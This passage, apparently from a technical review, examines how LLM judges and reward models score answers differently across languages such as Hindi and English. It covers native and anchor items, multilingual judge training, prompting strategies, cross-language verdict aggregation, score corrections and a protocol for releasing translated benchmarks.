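| Using one reward for training in many languages | Metric, plus scalar if the chatbot can choose its language | Compare the reward gap between the same good and bad answers in each language, and the reward of each answer with that of its translation |
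| Ranking chat models across languages | None for separate rankings; metric for an average over the same languages; scalar if the models answer in different languages | Compare the rankings with those of native speakers, and score answers of known quality in each language |

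## Repairs and what they achieve

Repairs to a benchmark or judge that works differently in Hindi than in English can aim at accuracy, agreement between languages or, less often, equal scores. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is consistent across languages but is right only half the time. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Hindi score can make the Hindi and English averages equal without changing accuracy.

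### Native items and translated anchors

If native speakers write and label the items, the benchmark avoids translation errors, borrowed English preferences and LLM judges' bias towards machine-translated text. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* measured this bias using passages in 30 languages from Belebele, a reading test. The researchers paired each passage with a machine back-translated version and asked LLM judges to choose between the two, in both orders. GPT-4o rarely preferred the machine version in languages with plenty of text, but did so much more often in those with less.

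This bias matters when the two responses in an item have different origins. In the Safety section of MM-Eval, only the harmful answers came from Google Translate, so a preference for translated text could help explain why most evaluators chose them.

Bilingual review takes less work than writing new items, but it still takes a lot. At five minutes per item, one reader would need about 240 hours to check the 2,869 items of M-RewardBench in one language. A language model can't yet replace that reader, since the best model that Thellmann and colleagues tested found only 44% of the passages that professional translators had marked.

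Native items have the drawback that scores on them aren't comparable between languages. A team can recover some comparability by adding a smaller set of parallel items as anchors, as psychologists do when they adapt a questionnaire. Suppose an evaluator gets these results:

| Items | English | Hindi | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel anchors | 85% | 80% | 0.35 |
| Native items | 88% | 70% | 1.15 |

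If the anchors are sound, the evaluator's ability is about 0.35 logits lower in Hindi. The other 0.8 logits of the gap on native items seem to come from the Hindi items being harder.

The anchor set can't be very small, however. With 100 anchors, the 0.35 has a standard error of almost 0.4 if the evaluator's errors in the two languages are unrelated. With 1,000, the standard error is still 0.12. MM-Eval has the necessary parts, non-parallel items and a parallel section in 122 languages, but no one appears to have linked them in this way.

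### Training evaluators on many languages

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained judges of three sizes from Qwen 2.5 models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write prompts in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, and five answers to each prompt, one for each grade from 1 to 5. They trained the judges on these answers, singly and in pairs, and on existing English examples and graded translations.

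*mR3* trained judges from Qwen3 models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the reasoning and verdicts. The researchers kept an example only if this model judged it correctly under three conditions: with everything in English, with the instructions in the language of the answer, and with both the instructions and the reasoning in that language. They also dropped examples that a smaller model always got right.

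Both studies measured accuracy:

| Judge | M-RewardBench, before and after training | MM-Eval, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 3B | 66.7% → 68.3% | 57.9% → 63.8% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 78.0% → 77.5% | 66.1% → 69.7% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 80.8% → 79.5% | 68.2% → 77.3% |
| mR3 4B | 84.5% → 87.6% | 80.1% → 82.6% |
| mR3 14B | 88.5% → 89.2% | 84.3% → 86.1% |

The largest gain, nine points for M-Prometheus 14B on MM-Eval, may be due to the test conditions. In *mR3*, the same untrained Qwen model scored 78.0%, slightly more than M-Prometheus. On IndoPref, which has labels from Indonesian annotators, *mR3* reports 70.0% for the Qwen model and only 48.2% for M-Prometheus 14B. A drop that large could come from a problem with the prompt or the answer format.

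Pombal and colleagues also trained versions of the 7B judge on different data. One learned only from English examples. The others also learned from French, Portuguese and Chinese examples, which were either machine translations or new examples that Claude wrote in those languages. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy and had it select the best of 30 answers to prompts in French, Chinese and Hindi. Another model then compared the selected answers with the chatbot's usual ones.

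| Data added to the English examples | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | Win rate of selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Translated | 78.2% | 62.8% | 66.5% |
| Written in each language | 76.9% | 64.8% | 68.7% |

Of the three judges, the one that selected the best answers had the lowest accuracy on M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark. Differences of one or two points might not reappear in another training run, but a developer who relied on that benchmark alone would have rejected the most useful judge.

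The chatbot experiments in *mR3* also show that a judge's accuracy doesn't fully predict how well a chatbot trained with it will perform. Training with mR3 14B raised a chatbot's win rate against GPT-4.1 Mini from 39.1% to 45.2% across 23 languages. Training with a Nemotron judge raised it to 47.0%, although that judge was about ten points less accurate than mR3 on MM-Eval. The chatbot trained with mR3 did better on tests of regional knowledge and mathematics.

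Neither study tested whether equally good answers get equal scores. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, M-Prometheus 14B still scored the same responses higher in English than in Arabic.

The translationese study proposes training a judge, DIBJudge, to reduce its preference for machine-translated text. The judge has two internal channels. One carries information relevant to the verdict, and the other absorbs signs of translation, such as how predictable the text is from an English version. A penalty discourages overlap between the channels, and only the first is used for the verdict. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the preference for machine-translated text by 56% to 80%, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on M-RewardBench was 91.4%, compared with 86.1% for the untrained Qwen3 8B. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers didn't test for equal scores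 either.

### Translating the answer or the instructions

A developer who can't retrain a judge can translate Hindi answers into English before the judge grades them. The judge then can't favour or penalise an answer for being in Hindi. But translation may correct clumsy writing or add mistakes, so the judge may grade a better or worse answer than the one the chatbot wrote.

Mehrabi and colleagues included this method in an October 2026 comparison of nine prompting strategies. The table shows how closely the judges' grades followed the human ratings of African-language translations under four of the strategies (rank correlations):

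| Strategy | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the judge a role suited to the task and language | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| English instructions, original text | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Instructions in the language of the text | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Translate the text into English first | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Translating into English gave the lowest correlation for three of the four judges. The test was unfavourable to this method because people were rating translation quality, and a second translation can hide the first one's faults. Translation might preserve factual correctness better, but the researchers didn't try the method on question answering or mathematics.

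The effect of a strategy also depended on the judge. When Mehrabi and colleagues wrote the instructions in the language of the answer, Gemma's average grade rose by 0.83 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Aya's fell by 0.32 on the same answers. For Yoruba answers, Aya's average grade fell by 2.16. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in grades, the choice of strategy 1.2%, and the interaction between them 5.6%. A prompt that works for one judge therefore needs to be tested again with another.

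Some of these effects may come from bad prompts. Gemma gave reference answers unusually low grades under the basic English prompt, so part of its rise may be a recovery from that low starting point. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages.

The study also compared grades between languages, but the overall averages can mislead. With instructions in the language of the answer, the average grades for English and the lower-resource languages differed by only 0.009 overall. But English averaged 0.21 higher on translation and 0.47 lower on mathematics, although the mathematics figure comes from only eight problems per language.

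Asking the judge to reason step by step gave the most consistent grades across languages, while assigning it a role gave the highest correlation with human ratings. The two results come from partly different tasks, because the researchers didn't use step-by-step reasoning on translations. Even so, consistency across languages is weak evidence on its own that a judge grades well.

In *mR3*, English instructions and English reasoning gave the highest accuracy before and after training. Reasoning in the language of the answer improved most with training, and became more accurate than the untrained models were in English. Reasoning in that language also lets local reviewers check a judge's reasons. Native speakers rated the factual accuracy of mR3's reasoning in their languages at 2.78 out of 3, compared with 2.06 for the untrained model.

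### Combining verdicts from several languages

Fu and Lu use disagreement between languages as a signal that a judge should reconsider. Their method, SEMJ (short for self-evolving multilingual judge), has four steps:

1. The judge translates an item into several languages, four in the main experiments.
2. It gives a verdict and a reason for each version separately.
3. If fewer than 80% of the pairs of verdicts match, the judge sees all the verdicts and reasons and tries again.
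4. It stops when the verdicts agree or after three rounds.

With four versions, the 80% threshold requires unanimity. A single dissenting verdict leaves only three of the six pairs matching, or 50%.

The study measured accuracy and agreement between languages, using questions with right answers. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B on tests of causal reasoning (XCOPA) and commonsense reasoning (Wino-X):

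| Method | XCOPA accuracy | XCOPA kappa | Wino-X accuracy | Wino-X kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 58.6% | 0.40 | 67.0% | 0.22 |
| Reconsidering in one language | 60.7% | 0.42 | 68.8% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote across languages | 49.0% | – | 50.4% | – |
| SEMJ | 63.4% | 0.45 | 72.9% | 0.39 |

Reconsidering in one language accounts for about 2 of the 4.7 points gained on XCOPA and 1.8 of the 6 on Wino-X. The other languages seem to contribute the rest. SEMJ also helped stronger judges, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on XCOPA from 82.8% to 85.4%.

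The majority vote did surprisingly badly, at about the level of guessing. This result may depend on how the researchers counted ties, which can occur in votes among an even number of languages. The three-model ensemble that Fu and Liu proposed also did not reliably outperform its best member.

With SEMJ, one item can require a dozen or more judgements as well as the translations. Fu and Lu suggest using its output to train a judge that needs only one pass, but they didn't test this.

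### Correcting scores or avoiding the comparison

Few repairs aim directly at equal scores. The per-language offset that Zhou and colleagues tested narrows the gap in pass rates but can't correct individual responses. Mahmood and colleagues propose a related correction for a panel of judges. They adjust each judge's scores in a language by subtracting its relative shift, meaning how unusually high or low it scores that language compared with the other judges.

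Applying the correction to five judges' M-RewardBench grades raised the agreement between languages on the judges' ranking by average score from a Kendall's tau of 0.43 to 0.90. The grades cost an estimated $195 to collect and required no new human labels. We would expect a rise, because the correction removes the differences that make this ranking vary.

They also report that the panel's agreement with the benchmark's labels rose from 68.7% to 76.6%. The correction as described can't explain this gain, which must come from some other part of the procedure. In each language, the amounts subtracted from the five judges add up to zero, so the panel's average margin between two responses stays the same.

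Another option is to avoid comparing scores across languages. In the single-language version of *CroCo*, a chatbot writes 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences picks a good and a bad one. The chatbot then learns from the pair. If the reward model scores every Danish answer too high by the same amount, the selection doesn't change. EuroLLM 9B's average test score rose in five of seven languages, by between 0.2 and 3.6 points, and fell slightly in English and Spanish. This shows that the reward model was useful within most of the languages, but it doesn't show that scores were comparable across them. The approach can't help a safety filter, which needs a score cutoff.

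### Checking judges against people

Any repair has to be checked in the language concerned. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in languages other than English. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human or reference labels in at least one of the languages where they used it. Eight reported no direct check, and the other two tested only whether the judge was consistent.

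In some of the 23 papers with a check, the check covered only the easiest language. For example, one judge for dialogue in five languages was compared with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without a check involved judging text in lower-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

The review recommends validating a judge in every target language, keeping some human evaluation and reporting statistical uncertainty. It also recommends documenting who the raters are and how well they know the language, considering older automatic measures where they work just as well, and testing cultural knowledge separately from language skill. Of the 33 papers, 15 relied on judges from a single model family, which makes that family's biases hard to notice.

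A small check can reveal large differences between languages. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human ratings of about 50 answers per language. On one set of questions, the judge accepted as many answers as people did when the requested language was English or Korean, but 11.3 percentage points fewer for Chinese and 14.0 fewer for Hindi. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that other judges were generous towards Hindi on other tasks, so a correction that works for one judge may make another worse.

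The Hindi figure is imprecise because it is based on only 50 answers. If the judge and the raters disagreed on a fifth of them, a rough 95% interval runs from 2 to 26 points. Narrowing the interval to 4 points either side of the estimate would take about 430 answers. The raters also had help from versions of the questions in English and their own languages, so their judgments are weaker evidence than a check by Hindi speakers would be.

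### When languages should disagree

Forcing a judge to give the same verdicts across languages can remove differences that native speakers would defend. A religious reader and a secular one may want different replies to a message about grief, and which group is the majority may differ between countries.

Suppose Hindi speakers and English speakers prefer different answers on 10% of items. An evaluator that matched both groups perfectly would have a flip rate of 10%. One that never changed its verdict between languages would be wrong in one of the two on each of those items, so its average accuracy couldn't exceed 95%.

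Too much pressure to agree across languages can reduce accuracy even when the right answer is the same everywhere. When Fu and Lu gave the judge more rounds of reconsideration, its accuracy peaked at three rounds and then fell, while agreement between languages kept rising.

This is a strong objection to using agreement as the goal for open-ended chat, and to training only on examples where the language made no difference. It is much weaker for mathematics or factual questions. It also doesn't apply to subtracting an offset, which leaves the order of answers within each language unchanged.

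A change in a judge's verdict between languages isn't evidence of a cultural difference. The judges that Yin tested changed 11% to 14% of their verdicts between English and Chinese on items with objectively better answers. Developers should preserve a difference if native speakers show it in their independent choices, and otherwise treat it as a possible error.

### A protocol for releasing a translated benchmark

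1. Decide which labels depend on correctness or a written policy and which depend on preference. Collect new votes for the second group, because preferences can differ even between countries that share a language, as ArabPref suggests for Lebanon and Saudi Arabia.
2. Use the best available translation system, then have bilingual readers compare both responses with the originals. Better translations raised accuracy on M-RewardBench, and automatic checks miss many errors.
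3. Ask native speakers who haven't seen the labels to choose between the responses, and ask English speakers to do the same with the originals. Publish both agreement rates from before any corrections. The later rates for M-RewardBench were higher partly because the researchers had resolved disagreements in favour of the benchmark's rules.
4. Replace items that depend on English with native ones. Deleting them, as Gureja and colleagues did, leaves skills such as judging rhyme and spelling less well tested. Keep enough approved parallel items in each section to serve as anchors.
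5. Run several evaluators on the parallel items in both answer orders, and include an exact repeat and an English paraphrase. In Yin's study, swapping the answers changed almost as many verdicts as changing the language.
6. Publish the scores of chosen and rejected responses in every language alongside accuracy. Accuracy alone would have hidden the gap between English and Ukrainian pass rates that Zhou and colleagues found.
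7. Test for differential item functioning (DIF), and have bilingual readers review flagged and unflagged items together. With only 25 evaluators, the test will find only drastic changes.
8. Report results by language and section, with the exact judge and prompt, and name the comparisons that the checks support. Changing the language of the instructions moved Gemma's and Aya's grades in opposite directions, so results from one set-up may not apply to another.
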